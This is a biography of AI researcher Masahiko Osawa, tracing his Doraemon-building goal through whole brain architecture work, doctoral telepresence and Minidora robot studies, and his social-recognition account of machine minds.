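# Masahiko Osawa: a professional biography of the researcher trying to build Doraemon

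## Keio University and the whole brain architecture group, up to 2015

Masahiko Osawa (大澤正彦) is a Japanese artificial intelligence researcher and an associate professor at Nihon University, where he directs the Research Institute for the Next-Generation Society (RINGS). He is known for his plan to build Doraemon by 2044. Doraemon is a robot cat from the twenty-second century and the title character of a manga by Fujiko F. Fujio that first appeared in 1969. He lives with Nobita, a good-natured schoolboy who is bad at nearly everything, and helps him out of trouble with gadgets from the future.

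Osawa has pursued the plan through two fields, artificial general intelligence (AGI) and human-agent interaction (HAI). Arakawa, Yamakawa and Ichise (2014), in *汎用人工知能の研究動向*, defined AGI as AI able to learn many different skills, as opposed to a system designed for one task. They wrote that most AI researchers had by then settled for single-task systems because nobody could see how to achieve AGI. Whole brain architecture (WBA) is a Japanese research programme that seeks AGI by building software modules modelled on the parts of the brain and connecting them. HAI is the study and design of how people relate to robots, on-screen characters and other artificial agents. HAI researchers treat person and agent together, and tourism.jp's *We Ask AI Researcher Mr. Masahiko Osawa What Travel Will Look Like* (2025) described his subject as "a single system consisting of humans and AI".

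He is a different person from Hirotaka Osawa (大澤博隆), who works on HAI at Keio University and has published with some of the same people.

### School, and three years away from technology

In *Building a Truly Caring Doraemon Through Japan’s World-Leading HAI Technology*, an interview in the winter 2026 issue of Keio University's magazine, Osawa said that even before he started elementary school he wanted to build Doraemon, and that he has never been able to explain why. When he told adults, they laughed or wished him luck without meaning it, and he stopped mentioning it.

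Osawa took up robots a little later, according to *心を感じるロボットをみんなでつくる* (2023), an interview in the Japanese journal *Ad Studies* (アド・スタディーズ). In the summer of fourth grade, he built a robot at a seminar at Shibaura Institute of Technology, but steered it so badly that he kept losing the robot fights. It occurred to him that the robot could move by itself, and he threw himself into electronics.

Osawa chose Tokyo Institute of Technology's technical high school because he wanted to spend his time making things. He came to computer science by chance, when he lost the draw for the mechanical engineering session at the school's trial day and was put in the computing session. What he heard there made him think computing might be a way to build Doraemon. By his own account, he began as by far the weakest student in the class. His classmates helped him, they divided exam preparation among themselves,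 and he finished at the top of the information systems course. He also competed in national programming and information-processing contests.

Osawa has given different accounts of why he then went to Keio. In 2023 he said he had wanted to go on to Tokyo Institute of Technology, but reconsidered and took a recommendation place at Keio to meet new people. In 2026 he said he had missed the internal recommendation for Tokyo Institute of Technology and had not studied for the general entrance examinations, which left him with admission by recommendation. The Japanese original of that interview, 塾's *日本が世界に誇る「HAI」のテクノロジーで人に寄り添う「ドラえもんを本気でつくる」* (2026), adds that he could have applied to two universities but applied only to Keio, on instinct. Both accounts can be true, but the later one is less flattering and explains more about his choice.

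At Keio's Faculty of Science and Technology, Osawa was among students who worked hard at their subjects and also cared about sport, music and going out. He told アド・スタディーズ about a karaoke evening with other students admitted by recommendation. Everyone was enjoying songs he had never heard, and he thought he might not be able to build Doraemon after all. Doraemon is at home among ordinary people, who love him, and Osawa wondered whether they would accept one made by somebody whose tastes and values were so far from theirs.

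As a remedy, he decided to avoid science and technology outside his required classes. He did so until the end of his third year, filling the time with student clubs, a volunteer group for children and a part-time job in a department store. Until then he had taken for granted that he would have to build Doraemon alone, and he credits this period with teaching him otherwise. This account comes from interviews he gave about a decade later, when other people's acceptance had become central to his thinking about robots. Hindsight may have made the karaoke evening seem more decisive than it felt at the time.

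He went back to technology in his fourth year, which began in April 2014, when Keio students join a laboratory. His laboratory worked intensively on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. Like its other members, he expected to produce intelligence by programming it. He later admitted thinking that the people in the laboratory that did HAI were playing with toy-like robots and that the result had nothing to do with intelligence. That year he also began to say in public that he wanted to build Doraemon, and he drew up a thirty-year plan for doing so. He won an IEEE Japan Chapter Young Researcher Award the same year and was the youngest person to do so, according to his profile in the journal. He graduated in 2015 at the top of his department.

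### The whole brain architecture study group

The ideas that shaped this first phase of Osawa's research came largely from outside his laboratory. In the summer of 2013, Hiroshi Yamakawa, then at Fujitsu Laboratories, began discussing with Yuuji Ichisugi of the National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology and Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo whether progress in deep learning and neuroscience had brought a brain-like AI within reach. They turned these talks into a study group at the end of that year, as Yamakawa told 小野 (2015) in *人工知能が人類を超える時、 何が起きるのか?*. In the Future of Life Institute's *Full Transcript* (2017), Yamakawa gave the date of the first open meeting as 19 December 2013.

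The group's central hypothesis is that the brain gets its abilities by combining several learning machines, each with a well-defined function, and that engineers can match or exceed human intelligence by building counterparts of those machines and connecting them in a similar way. The fullest early argument for this is in Ichisugi (2014), *全脳アーキテクチャの解明を足がかりとした汎用人工知能の実現可能性*. Ichisugi wrote that neuroscientists already had computational models, though incomplete ones, of the main organs involved in intelligence. In these models, the basal ganglia do reinforcement learning, which means using rewards to learn which actions to take. The hippocampus serves as a general-purpose memory. The neocortex, the brain's outer sheet of about fifty areas, finds regularities in unlabelled sensory data. Ichisugi favoured the hypothesis that it works as a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by probabilities.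 He compared the basal ganglia and the hippocampus to a computer's processor and memory. The remaining task was to find out how the organs work together.

Ichisugi pointed out that nearly all the successful models in computational neuroscience are ordinary information processing that a computer can easily reproduce. He called the common objection that the brain must run on some undiscovered principle a modern form of vitalism. He attributed the brain's superior performance to knowledge about the world that evolution had built into it. This gave engineers a reason to read neuroscience, since the brain's anatomy offers clues to that knowledge.

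Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that the programme uses the brain only as a coarse reference. One reason he gave for using it was that people should find it easier to communicate with an AI built along human lines. Another was that a shared plan lets many developers contribute to one system, which he thought would make it harder for any one of them to own the result. Ichisugi warned in his paper that artificial brains would have no natural lifespan and could easily copy and modify themselves, so he wanted governments to regulate highly intelligent robots as potential weapons.

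The hypothesis's backers knew it might be wrong. In 2017 Yamakawa supposed, for the sake of argument, that researchers had finished a third of the work. In *The whole brain architecture approach* (2021), Yamakawa conceded that neuroscientists had described the operating principles of only a few brain regions, and that something might still be missing even when all the modules seemed to work together.

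The study group met every other month, and its organisers invited speakers from machine learning, neuroscience and cognitive architecture, in which researchers try to model the mind's functions as one system. It became a popular meeting place, and by 2017 more than 4,300 people had joined on Facebook. Nobuo Kawakami, chairman of the internet company Dwango, came to the third meeting and liked it, and in October 2014 Dwango opened an artificial intelligence laboratory with Yamakawa as its director. Osawa was among the students who attended the group, which was a few months old when he returned to technology in the spring of 2014. It let him meet people outside Keio who were working on AI, on a question much closer to Doraemon than most AI research at the time.

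### WBA Future Leaders

In the summer of 2014, while he was still an undergraduate, Osawa founded WBA Future Leaders (全脳アーキテクチャ若手の会) with other young people from the study group. It was separate from the organisation that Yamakawa, Ichisugi and Matsuo ran. Its members included AI researchers and specialists in neuroscience, psychology and design.

That mixture suited the WBA programme. Arakawa and his co-authors had argued the same year that AGI would need robotics, linguistics, psychology and brain science as well as machine learning, and that each researcher would have to learn the basics of the others' fields. The mixture also suited Osawa, who holds that knowledge of AI alone will not produce Doraemon and who had just spent three years coming to want collaborators. Designers are the surprising members, because a group concerned only with brain-like software would have had little need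 for them. Someone who wants people to love the finished robot has good reason to invite them.

Osawa says the group grew to about 2,500 members and that people at the time called it one of the largest AI communities in Japan. Neither claim looks inflated, given that 4,300 people had joined the parent study group on Facebook. Large groups like this usually have many more listeners than researchers, though, so the membership is better evidence of his ability to gather people than of scientific output. Still, it was unusual for an undergraduate in his first year of research to start such a group.

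Osawa founded Future Leaders in the summer of his fourth undergraduate year (2014), according to both the Keio University profile printed with the 2026 interview and the 2023 interview. The English version of the 2026 interview can suggest a later date. There Osawa first describes an AI symposium on the Keio campus, which the English text places in the first year of his master's course, then mentions the study group, and then says that he "later" founded Future Leaders. The Japanese original in 塾 places the symposium in his undergraduate days. Both versions describe Yamakawa as head of the Dwango laboratory at the time of the symposium, and that laboratory did not exist until October 2014, so the symposium came after the founding. "Later" must therefore mean later than Osawa's first visits to the study group. He said in 2023 that he heard the symposium talks around the time he moved on to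 his master's course, which points to the months around April 2015.

### Yamakawa's part in his career

Yamakawa never supervised Osawa's degree work, but he gave him a research programme and the company of others who took it seriously. He belonged to an older generation of neural-network researchers. After a physics degree, he wrote his doctoral thesis on reinforcement learning and joined Fujitsu in 1992. He had wanted to build a brain-like creative intelligence long before deep learning made the idea respectable. In 2015 he became head of the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a non-profit that promotes open development of brain-like AI.

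The connection continued after Osawa's student years. In his 2021 paper, Yamakawa thanks Osawa and ten others for their cooperation in developing its method. Very few people know neuroscience thoroughly and can also write the software, so the method divides the work. Brain specialists first draw up a reference document with two layers, a wiring diagram of the brain's circuits and a chart matching each circuit to what it might be computing. Programmers, who need to know little about neurons, then build from the chart.

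His worked example is the basal ganglia. Where the wiring diagram shows a group of cells that sends out dopamine, the chart has a component that calculates how far a reward differed from what the system expected. Part of a region called the striatum corresponds to a component that estimates the value of possible actions. The common diagram also helps when two teams write programs for different tasks. If both programs contain a component for the same circuit, the teams can see the overlap and merge the two components into one. Yamakawa hopes that repeated merging will let a system carry knowledge from one task to another.

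The line thanking Osawa doesn't show how much of this came from him. Yamakawa credits other people separately for the wiring data, the software and the procedure for filling gaps in the chart, so Osawa's contribution was to the overall way of working. The acknowledgement does show that he took part in the WBA programme as a researcher as well as an organiser of its younger followers.

### The symposium

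Yamakawa spoke at the Keio symposium, as did Hiroshi Ishiguro, the Osaka University roboticist. A talk on interaction and intelligence by Michita Imai, a Keio professor, changed Osawa's direction. Osawa told アド・スタディーズ that until then he had thought of intelligence as something inside a computer or a robot, and had cared only about what happened there. Deep learning and whole brain architecture both fit that view. Listening to Imai, he began to suspect that interaction was the essence of intelligence, and that he might get closer to building Doraemon by looking outside the machine.

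Osawa argues that intelligence exists only in combination with an environment in which it can function, and he gives two examples. A naked human in outer space or on the sea floor dies, and so stops being an intelligent system. A Japanese speaker with no English who goes abroad still passes for an intelligent system but has trouble communicating. If intelligence were simply a program, changing the environment should make no difference, because the program is the same in the deep sea as on land.

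As a general theory, this is easy to dispute. The traveller has lost the means to show his intelligence, but that does not mean he has lost any of it. Osawa's claim, though, is partly about the robot he wants to build. A robot that nobody could get along with would fail as Doraemon however good its program was, so the people around it have to be considered from the start. He decided that he had to study Nobita and Doraemon together, and from the second year of his master's course he worked under Imai, in the field he had dismissed as playing with toys.

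## Doctoral research with Michita Imai, 2016–2020

Osawa moved to Michita Imai's laboratory in Keio's Department of Information and Computer Science in April 2016 and stayed until he finished his doctorate four years later. Imai specialises in interactive AI, according to Keio University. Much of the laboratory's work listed in *海馬に着目したRBMベース認知アーキテクチャの開発*, the public record of Osawa's doctoral grant, concerns what a person and a machine can guess about each other. Members worked on chatbots that used a model of the user to decide when to speak, on learning programs that explained their own behaviour, and on where a robot should look. One student tried to work out the strategy behind moves in Go.

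Osawa kept working on brain-like AI during his doctoral research with Imai. Yamakawa co-authored several papers on the same list. Osawa was first author of a 2018 paper, written with Yamakawa, Imai and four others, on using a map of functions to guide the development of AGI. That map sounds close to the chart of brain functions in Yamakawa's later method, and the paper may be part of the reason Yamakawa thanked him in 2021.

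### Deciding which module acts

A system that combines many learning modules needs a way to resolve conflicts between their outputs, such as when one module selects moving a robot forward and another selects turning it. In *Arbitration of multiple learner and application of cognitive architecture using accumulator* (2016), Osawa, Yuta Ashihara, Daiki Shimada, Satoshi Kurihara and Imai looked to the prefrontal cortex for a solution.

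An accumulator adds up evidence for each possible action and triggers one when its total passes a threshold. The same five researchers explained the biology behind it in a second report, *Proposal of Hierarchical Derepression Model using Prefrontal Accumulator Model* (Ashihara, Osawa and colleagues, 2017). Patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex struggle with other people and with everyday problems, apparently because they cannot order their actions to serve a goal. Other neuroscientists had modelled the start of a spontaneous movement as a signal building up to a threshold. On this view, the prefrontal cortex holds actions back and then releases them.

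There was also a practical reason to hold actions back. A robot controller that uses deep learning usually turns each output into a movement immediately, so the robot moves at every time step and many of its movements are useless.

Ashihara and colleagues first tried the accumulator on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images in ten categories. They trained three neural networks on 50,000 of the images. To classify a new image, the first network adds its score for each category to a running total. If no category's total passes the threshold, the second network adds its scores, and then the third if needed. The best version got 79.1% of the test images right, compared with 76.1% for the best single network. Averaging the three networks' outputs got 79.5% right, and the researchers accepted that they could not claim an advantage over that method. An accumulator might still save computation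 by stopping early on easy images, but they gave no figures for this.

Their other test suits the idea better because a robot can sometimes usefully do nothing, while a classifier must always give an answer. They simulated a small wheeled robot taking penalty kicks. Its base module kept it still. The two modules above it were a set of simple reflexes and a deep Q-network, a neural network that learns the value of each action from rewards. These two modules sent their chosen actions to the accumulator, and the robot stayed still and observed its surroundings until one action had enough support.

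The simulated robot earned up to one point for getting the ball near the goal and a full point for scoring, and it lost a point if it had not scored within ten seconds. After 13 hours of training, the deep Q-network alone could score only from certain starting positions. The combined system scored more often after the same training time, but the researchers did not say by how much and left measurement for later. The trial is therefore encouraging but does not show whether the accumulator or the hand-written reflexes made the difference.

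Osawa and his colleagues later called the rule the accumulator based arbitration model and presented it at an international conference on neural information processing in November 2017. By then Osawa had put a simple form of it into a robot that people could talk through.

### The telepresence robot

A telepresence robot lets a remote operator see and hear through it, while the people around it talk to it as if it were the operator. Engineers usually try to make this experience as vivid as possible. In *Learning of Unpleasant Stimuli and Expressing Avoiding Behavior of Semi-Autonomous Telepresence Robot* (2017), Osawa and Imai asked what happens when that vividness becomes unpleasant.

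Osawa and Imai built a robot without wheels that the conversation partner held by a grip. It had a camera, a display that turned from side to side, and a binaural microphone, which records sound roughly as two human ears hear it. The operator wore earphones and a head-mounted display. Because the partner controlled the distance, the operator could do little about somebody who came too close or shouted. They wanted this weakness because it made the problem easy to study.

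*A Robot for Test Bed Aimed at Improving Telepresence System* (Osawa and Imai, 2019), a later journal article, describes their first trial, in which three men talked freely through the robot. The men were most satisfied when the sound was binaural and the partner held the robot, but that combination also gave them the most unpleasant sensations. Some described the sounds as creepy or ticklish, a feeling that turning down the volume would not have removed.

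For a more controlled test, Osawa and Imai wrote a one-minute scene containing 15 possible irritants and recorded it under four conditions, with either binaural or mono sound and with the actor either holding the robot or leaving it on a desk. Ten men and one woman in their twenties watched the recordings and rated them. Binaural sound increased their enjoyment and sense of being there, but it also tended to increase the number of things they found unpleasant. Holding the robot clearly affected only how easy the video was to watch, although the researchers had expected camera shake to bother people. The only three things that more than half the viewers disliked were sounds: fingers in the microphone, breath blown into it, and a loud voice.

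Osawa and Imai then trained a neural network to recognise those sounds. Two people recorded a minute of each sound at each ear of the microphone, and read aloud from the opening of Osamu Dazai's story "Run, Melos!" as an example of harmless speech. The researchers used an echo state network, whose internal connections are random and fixed. Only the final layer learns, by linear regression, which makes training fast. The network had 32 inputs, 300 internal units and a single output, a number representing how unpleasant the sound was at that moment.

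The accumulator turned that number into a decision to act:

A(t) = r·A(t−1) + y(t)

Here y(t) is the network's latest output, A(t) is the accumulated evidence, and r is the share of the previous total carried over at each step. Osawa and Imai set r to 0.3 and the threshold to 1.5. When A(t) passed the threshold, the robot reacted and A(t) returned to zero, which kept one burst of evidence from triggering the same reaction repeatedly.

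If the network gives a steady output of 1.0, the total rises from 1.0 to 1.3 to 1.39 and levels off near 1.43 (1.0 divided by 0.7), so the robot never reacts. With a steady output of 1.2, the total reaches 1.56 at the second step and the robot reacts. A steady output must exceed 1.05 to trigger a reaction. A single reading of 1.4, with no output before or after it, doesn't trigger one, and less than 3% of it remains in the total three steps later. The rule therefore screens out brief mistakes by the network, but it retains little of any output after a few steps.

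The accumulator in this robot received input from only one network, so it decided whether to act but did not have to choose among several modules. The experiment therefore tested whether the rule was useful as a trigger. It made no progress on the original problem of arbitration beyond the penalty-kick work.

When the total passed the threshold, the robot stopped sending sound to the operator. At the same moment, it turned its display about 30 degrees and gave a short falling beep, which every listener in an earlier study by other researchers had heard as negative. The movement and the beep signaled to the partner that something was wrong.

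### What the operators reported

Ten men and two women in their twenties then operated the robot from another room. Each tried three systems in random order: one that avoided unpleasant sounds automatically, one in which the operator had to trigger the avoidance, and one with no avoidance. An experimenter sat with the robot and made the three sounds. The operators rated each system on seven-point scales after using it.

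They preferred both kinds of avoidance to none. They enjoyed the conversation more, were more willing to use the robot again and had a better impression of the person speaking to them. Osawa and Imai had expected this. They had also expected automatic avoidance to do about as well as manual avoidance if detection was good enough, but it did better, with clearly lower unpleasantness ratings for two of the three sounds.

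This is mostly because operators had to hear an unpleasant sound before reacting to it, while the robot could sometimes cut the sound off before they noticed it. Interviews afterwards showed that several operators had not realised that the experimenter had made some of the sounds. Some also said that it felt rude to the other person to trigger the avoidance themselves, but not when the robot did it for them.

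Automatic avoidance had no clear advantage for the loud voice. Osawa and Imai suggested that the shout often ended before the robot could respond, and that the network was less accurate with loud voices than with the other two sounds.

Twelve people can show a large and consistent difference, especially when each of them tries every system, so the result is good evidence that early avoidance made these three sounds less unpleasant for these young adults. But the group was too small to give a reliable estimate of how much less unpleasant, or to rule out a difference for the loud voice, where none was found. Osawa and Imai acknowledged that they could not extend the findings to elderly users. No operator tried a system that cut the sound without the beep and the turn, so the ratings cannot separate relief at the silence from satisfaction that the robot objected.

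The detector's network classified only 75% of the test recordings correctly on its own, but with the accumulator it missed none of the unpleasant sounds in the experiment and raised no false alarms. However, Osawa and Imai had adjusted the settings beforehand so that the system would catch exactly these sounds, and ordinary conversation would be a harder test.

The journal article added a threshold that changed with the operator. Each time the operator reported discomfort, the threshold moved partway towards a new target, and it drifted back towards its default while the system detected no discomfort. Osawa and Imai tried this on two men. One disliked breath and fingers in the microphone but did not mind a loud voice, and the robot learned to react only to the first two. The other was sensitive to loud voices, and the robot became quick to react to them. The test showed that the method works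 as designed, but two people are too few to show how often it would suit a new user.

In *The 6th SIG-AGI* (2017), a collection from the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, Kohei Okuoka, Osawa and two colleagues reported on people who attended meetings through a robot that moved partly by itself. They distinguished voluntary movements, such as looking at an object, from involuntary ones, such as blinking. Automating the voluntary movements seemed to make the experience unpleasant for the operator.

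The same four researchers later found that the robot's viewers and operators had conflicting preferences. People watching the robot on video generally liked it better when it made some movements automatically. Eight people operating it disliked having voluntary movements automated, because the robot kept looking back at the presenter's face when they were trying to read a chart. Turning away from a breath in the ear is closer to a reflex, which may be why operators were glad to have the robot do that automatically.

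### Minidora as a milestone

While testing these parts, Osawa also needed an intermediate goal for the whole system. AGI and a complete Doraemon were both too far away to guide a student's next project. In *Anthropomorphic Character as a Milestone of Artificial General Intelligence Research*, Osawa, Kawasaki and colleagues (2017) proposed first building a character with limited mental abilities. They chose Minidora, a small character from *Doraemon* who cannot speak human language but seems to understand people and to think much as they do.

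Osawa and colleagues saw Minidora's need for human help as an advantage. If a person can fill in what the robot leaves out, engineers can build something useful before they have solved every part of intelligence. The researchers also thought a robot that needs help could have social value. Osawa had a further reason for leaving out speech. He told Keio University that he deliberately avoided natural language early in his research because he felt it might obscure the essence of intelligence.

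The proposal also gave brain-like AI a use before it reached human level. Earlier that year, Osawa and Imai (2017) had noted in *A Practical Application of Rodent-Level Cognitive Architecture to HAI* that researchers taking a biological approach considered rodent-level general intelligence an important milestone but had suggested few practical uses for it. Osawa and Imai looked for one in HAI. A character who gets by without language is a sensible role for a machine with roughly a rat's abilities, since a rat cannot talk either.

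Two companion reports in the JSAI collection describe the team's next work. Kunimasa Kawasaki, Osawa and others designed a small robot that could express itself by moving its arms, changing its face and driving around. Hirokazu Kiyomaru, Osawa and Imai tested whether a player without language could play shiritori, a Japanese game in which each word must begin with the last sound of the word before. After *sakura* (cherry blossom), for example, the next word must start with *ra*, and a small child might well say *rappa* (trumpet). The rules narrow the choice so much that the listener may be able to guess the word from an expressive noise.

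Kiyomaru and his co-authors gave their player a kindergarten child's vocabulary and recorded the sounds with voice actors. Their results suggested that people could play against it, which shows how much a listener contributes to a conversation. But the researchers chose shiritori because it is unusually predictable, so success there gives little idea of how well people would understand the same robot if it made an unexpected request.

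The proposal argues from examples and doesn't measure the main quantities. Osawa and colleagues assumed that Minidora shares people's mental model, meaning their understanding of what is going on, but someone would have to test this in a real robot. A test could compare what the robot was trying to convey with what strangers thought it meant, and record how much help they had to give. Without such measurements, a charming robot with very little ability of its own could be mistaken for progress towards AGI. Osawa might answer that people's willingness to help is part of what he wants to build, but an engineer would still need to know whether next year's robot could do more or the people helping it were just more patient.

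By then, Osawa was showing his work in public. Keio's yearly science and technology fair, Keio Techno-Mall, took place at the Tokyo International Forum on 15 December 2017. The organiser, the Keio Leading-edge Laboratory of Science and Technology (KLL), promised more than 100 exhibits (KLL, 2017) and later put the attendance at 2,005 (KLL, 2022). The Keio University interview includes a photograph of Osawa at the fair's award ceremony and another of a communication robot he developed with younger students. The captions do not identify the prize or the robot, or indicate whether this was the robot at the fair.

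### Fellowship, prizes and doctorate

From April 2017 to March 2020, Osawa held a Japan Society for the Promotion of Science fellowship for students starting a doctorate. It came with 3.1 million yen for research. His project was to build a cognitive architecture centered on the hippocampus and modeled on rodents, using restricted Boltzmann machines, which are two-layer neural networks that learn patterns in unlabeled input.

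The grant record lists 62 results, including 48 conference presentations, five web pages and eight journal pieces, four of which were peer-reviewed. Other people are first authors of about three-quarters of the presentations, so the total is a poor measure of what Osawa did alone. The record does show how many people he was already working with.

He also won an encouragement award from the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence, for its thirtieth anniversary in 2016, and another from the Japanese Neural Network Society's national conference in 2017, according to the profile in アド・スタディーズ. At the 2017 conference, he presented two ways of automatically setting the size of a restricted Boltzmann machine. The Masason Foundation, which SoftBank founder Masayoshi Son set up to support gifted young people, chose him as a member.

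Keio awarded Osawa a doctorate in engineering on 23 March 2020. The National Diet Library's catalogue gives the English title of his thesis as "Mutual adaptation of human and agents towards artificial general intelligence". The title does not mention the hippocampus, which had been at the centre of his fellowship project. In his report on the fellowship's final year, *Development of RBM-Based Cognitive Architecture Focused on the Hippocampus*, he explained that combining engineering, neuroscience and cognitive science had led him to define AGI by whether people accept it as such. He concluded that mutual adaptation was especially important for winning that acceptance, and that the techniques he had developed would make it easier.

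The telepresence robot is an example of what he meant by mutual adaptation. The robot adjusts its threshold to the operator, and the partner learns from its beep and turn to stop blowing into the microphone. Osawa and Imai measured only the operator's side. An experimenter played the partner and made the sounds on purpose, so the experiments could not show whether real partners would learn to behave differently. They also measured comfort, and a user can be comfortable with a robot without thinking it has general intelligence. That mutual adaptation would lead people to accept a robot as AGI was still a hypothesis when he graduated. He continued to study mutual adaptation at Nihon University, later with language models.

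Osawa told アド・スタディーズ in 2023 that he was the only researcher in Japan with a doctorate on AGI. This claim may be true of theses that name AGI as their subject, since few Japanese researchers used the term when he was a student. It is harder to defend if the count includes work on cognitive architectures or on machines that learn many skills, which other researchers had pursued under different names.

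## The 2020 book and his account of a robot with a mind

Osawa explained his plan to general readers in *Doraemon wo Honki de Tsukuru* (Building Doraemon for Real), a 202-page paperback that PHP Institute published in February 2020, a month before he received his doctorate. The National Diet Library's catalogue summary describes him as a rising researcher who is seriously trying to build Minidora and has views on the future of people and robots. According to a note accompanying アド・スタディーズ's 2023 interview, the book is written in plain language and runs from his early longing for Doraemon to the trial and error of making Minidora in the laboratory.

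The book already contains the rule that something is Doraemon when people accept it as Doraemon, and the rest of his account depends on this rule. In the conference paper *社会的承認によって定義された心がある AI* (飯田 and 大澤, 2025), Ayu Iida of Nihon University and Osawa trace the rule to the book and to Osawa's doctoral thesis. They cite only papers from 2024 for his three-step method of building a robot with a mind, although he had described the steps in the 2023 interview. The method therefore seems to date from after the book.

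There is little evidence of how people received the book. CiNii, a Japanese index of academic publications and library holdings, lists it at 100 libraries, so librarians thought it worth buying. The note in アド・スタディーズ praised his view of relations between people and AI as helpful for thinking about a happy society with AI, but the magazine had just interviewed him and was unlikely to be critical. Osawa told tourism.jp in 2025 that people no longer hesitated when he said he wanted to build Doraemon. He attributed the change to research results and better arguments, and it is unclear how much the book contributed.

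### Two ways to define Doraemon

Osawa told アド・スタディーズ that there are two ways to decide when Doraemon is finished. An engineer can list the functions it must have and stop when it has them all, which Osawa calls definition by a set of functional requirements. Or it can count as Doraemon because everyone thinks it is Doraemon, which he calls definition by social recognition.

He tried the first way on a small detail by asking his Twitter followers whether Doraemon's head should be hard or soft. About 60% said hard and 40% soft. A robot built to the majority's answer would not match the Doraemon that many other people imagine. People of different generations and cultures have kept different versions of Doraemon alive, and Osawa did not want to overrule any of them with a specification.

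The poll shows why people would struggle to agree on a list of requirements. It gives less support to his alternative, because winning everyone's acceptance is harder than winning a vote. Osawa didn't ask whether people who imagine a hard head would still accept a soft-headed robot after getting to know it. He has to assume they would, which may well be true.

飯田 and 大澤 wrote the two rules out formally. Let x be an artefact, Y a label such as "Doraemon", and R(Y) the set of functions that Y requires:

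Functional requirements: x is Y if x has every function in R(Y).

Social recognition: x is Y if every subject s believes that x is Y.

A belief here means whatever a subject takes to be true about the world. Iida and Osawa admit that unanimity is unrealistic and suggest two ways of relaxing the second rule. The first requires only that everyone hold the belief from some point after they start interacting with x, which gives doubters time to change their minds. The second limits the judges to one community, so that x is Y in that community. A robot could then be Doraemon in Osawa's laboratory but not in a nearby school. This fits what Osawa told Keio University in 2026. Because each person has their own image of Doraemon, he expects to complete the project in 2044 without producing a single version that the whole world agrees on.

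Osawa extends the rule to friendship. People are friends because they think they are, and hardly anyone checks first whether they exchange messages once a week and help each other in trouble. He believes minds work the same way. Everyone feels sure that they and other people have minds, although nobody has found an organ of the mind and people don't agree on which functions a mind consists of. He therefore proposes that if everyone accepts that a robot has a mind, it has one.

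The step from friendship to minds is the weakest part of the argument. Whether two people are friends depends largely on what they think of each other, but a castaway whom everyone has forgotten still gets hungry and frightened, and has a mind whatever other people believe. The formal rule covers only artefacts, so the castaway is not a counterexample to it, but Osawa then has to explain why a robot's mind should depend on recognition when a castaway's does not.

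Iida and Osawa's example of pets raises a similar difficulty. People say that a dog is pleased or a cat is angry, and these guesses help them get along with the animal. But Iida and Osawa also hold that animals with such different brains must have mental states quite unlike ours. If so, people can agree about an animal's mental state, find their agreement useful, and still be wrong about it.

### Three steps towards a mind

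In the first step, Osawa wants to build a robot that makes people feel it has a mind, and to work out what in their thinking produces that feeling. His example is a rubbish-bin robot by Michio Okada of Toyohashi University of Technology. The bin has no hand to pick up litter, so it shuffles about beside the litter until children notice and put it in the bin.

Okada calls such machines weak robots. The Japan Institute for Overseas Investment (JOI, 2022) described them in its magazine as robots that are bad at some things and need help from the people around them to finish a task. A text about them entered a Japanese-language textbook for primary schools in 2020. In an article for アド・スタディーズ (2022), Okada contrasted them with the usual practice of adding functions until a machine can work without human help. He noticed that people want to help a serving robot that hesitates in a restaurant or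 a robot vacuum cleaner stuck in a corner. They move furniture out of the vacuum cleaner's way and feel a little pleased, as if they were tidying the room with it.

The bin suits Osawa's purpose because it achieves a lot with very little. Children assume it has an aim ("it wants the litter") and pick up the litter for it. Osawa and colleagues had relied on the same kind of help when they proposed Minidora.

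In the second step, engineers program the robot with the model of how people come to sense a mind. The robot can then attribute beliefs and wishes to people. Iida and Osawa call this an other-model, meaning one that predicts and interprets another's mental states and behaviour.

In the third step, the robot applies the same program to itself. Suppose it has learned to interpret a child's outstretched arm as a wish for a book on the shelf. When its own arm moves towards the shelf, it can interpret that movement in the same way and conclude that it wants the book. The other-model has become a self-model. Iida and Osawa find this plausible because people also reason in both directions, guessing that others feel as they would and copying what has worked for somebody else.

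None of the steps involves writing a program called "mind", as Osawa would once have set out to do. But only the first step has an example as simple as the bin, and the other two are much harder. *AI and World Models* (2026) gives a reason to doubt the second. It argues that an AI's theory of its users' minds will be unreliable if it follows human theories of mind, partly because the AI often has little evidence about what a particular user is thinking.

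The first step creates a problem for the third. The bin shows that people will sense a mind in a container that moves in the right way. A robot that faithfully copied this habit would sense a mind in the bin too. If it then found a mind in its own movements, that judgment would be no more reliable than its judgment about the bin. Osawa could avoid this by giving the robot a stricter model than the one people use, but he would then have to say what that model should look for, which would bring back a list of requirements.

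### Dennett's three stances

Osawa explains what it means to sense a mind using the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of predicting what a thing will do. Osawa illustrates them with a smartphone. In the physical stance, you treat the phone as an object that obeys the laws of physics, so you expect it to fall if you let go of it.

When you swipe a phone's screen, you expect the next page to appear because you have learned how the phone works as a product. Relying on its rules in this way is called the design stance. Nobody works out what the phone will do from electric charge and the movement of electrons, although this is possible in principle.

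When a friend phones, you wonder what she wants and start talking, without thinking about the physics or the software that turns your voice into a signal. You are predicting and interpreting her behaviour through her beliefs and aims. This is the intentional stance. Osawa equates taking this stance towards something with sensing a mind in it.

He wants people to be able to understand technology in this third way because it makes unfamiliar things easier to accept. People are wary of "a new AI technology" but not of a new employee who introduces herself, although both are new to them. They assume that the employee is roughly like other people, and that is enough for them to say "good morning" to her. Nobody can check what is in her mind, but social life would stop if everyone insisted on checking first.

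In another of his examples, a grandparent cannot understand a smartphone and gives up, until a grandchild offers to practise together. Osawa wants the technology itself to do what the grandchild does. People who dislike manuals could then use it as easily as those who enjoy them. He describes the social purpose of his research as making science and technology serve everyone.

The phone call illustrates the stance well but is a poor model for a robot. The phone only carries the voice of a friend who has the beliefs and aims, whereas with a robot there may be nobody at the other end. The new employee is also a favourable case, because she has a human brain and upbringing, so the assumption that she is like other people is mostly correct. Somebody who makes the same assumption about a robot may find it easier to talk to but harder to predict when it fails, and knowing its design is more useful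 for that prediction.

Dennett held that a thing has beliefs if people can reliably predict its behaviour in many situations by assuming that it has them. This test is stricter than Osawa's, because people can agree that a robot has a mind and still predict its behaviour badly.

### Recognition and deception

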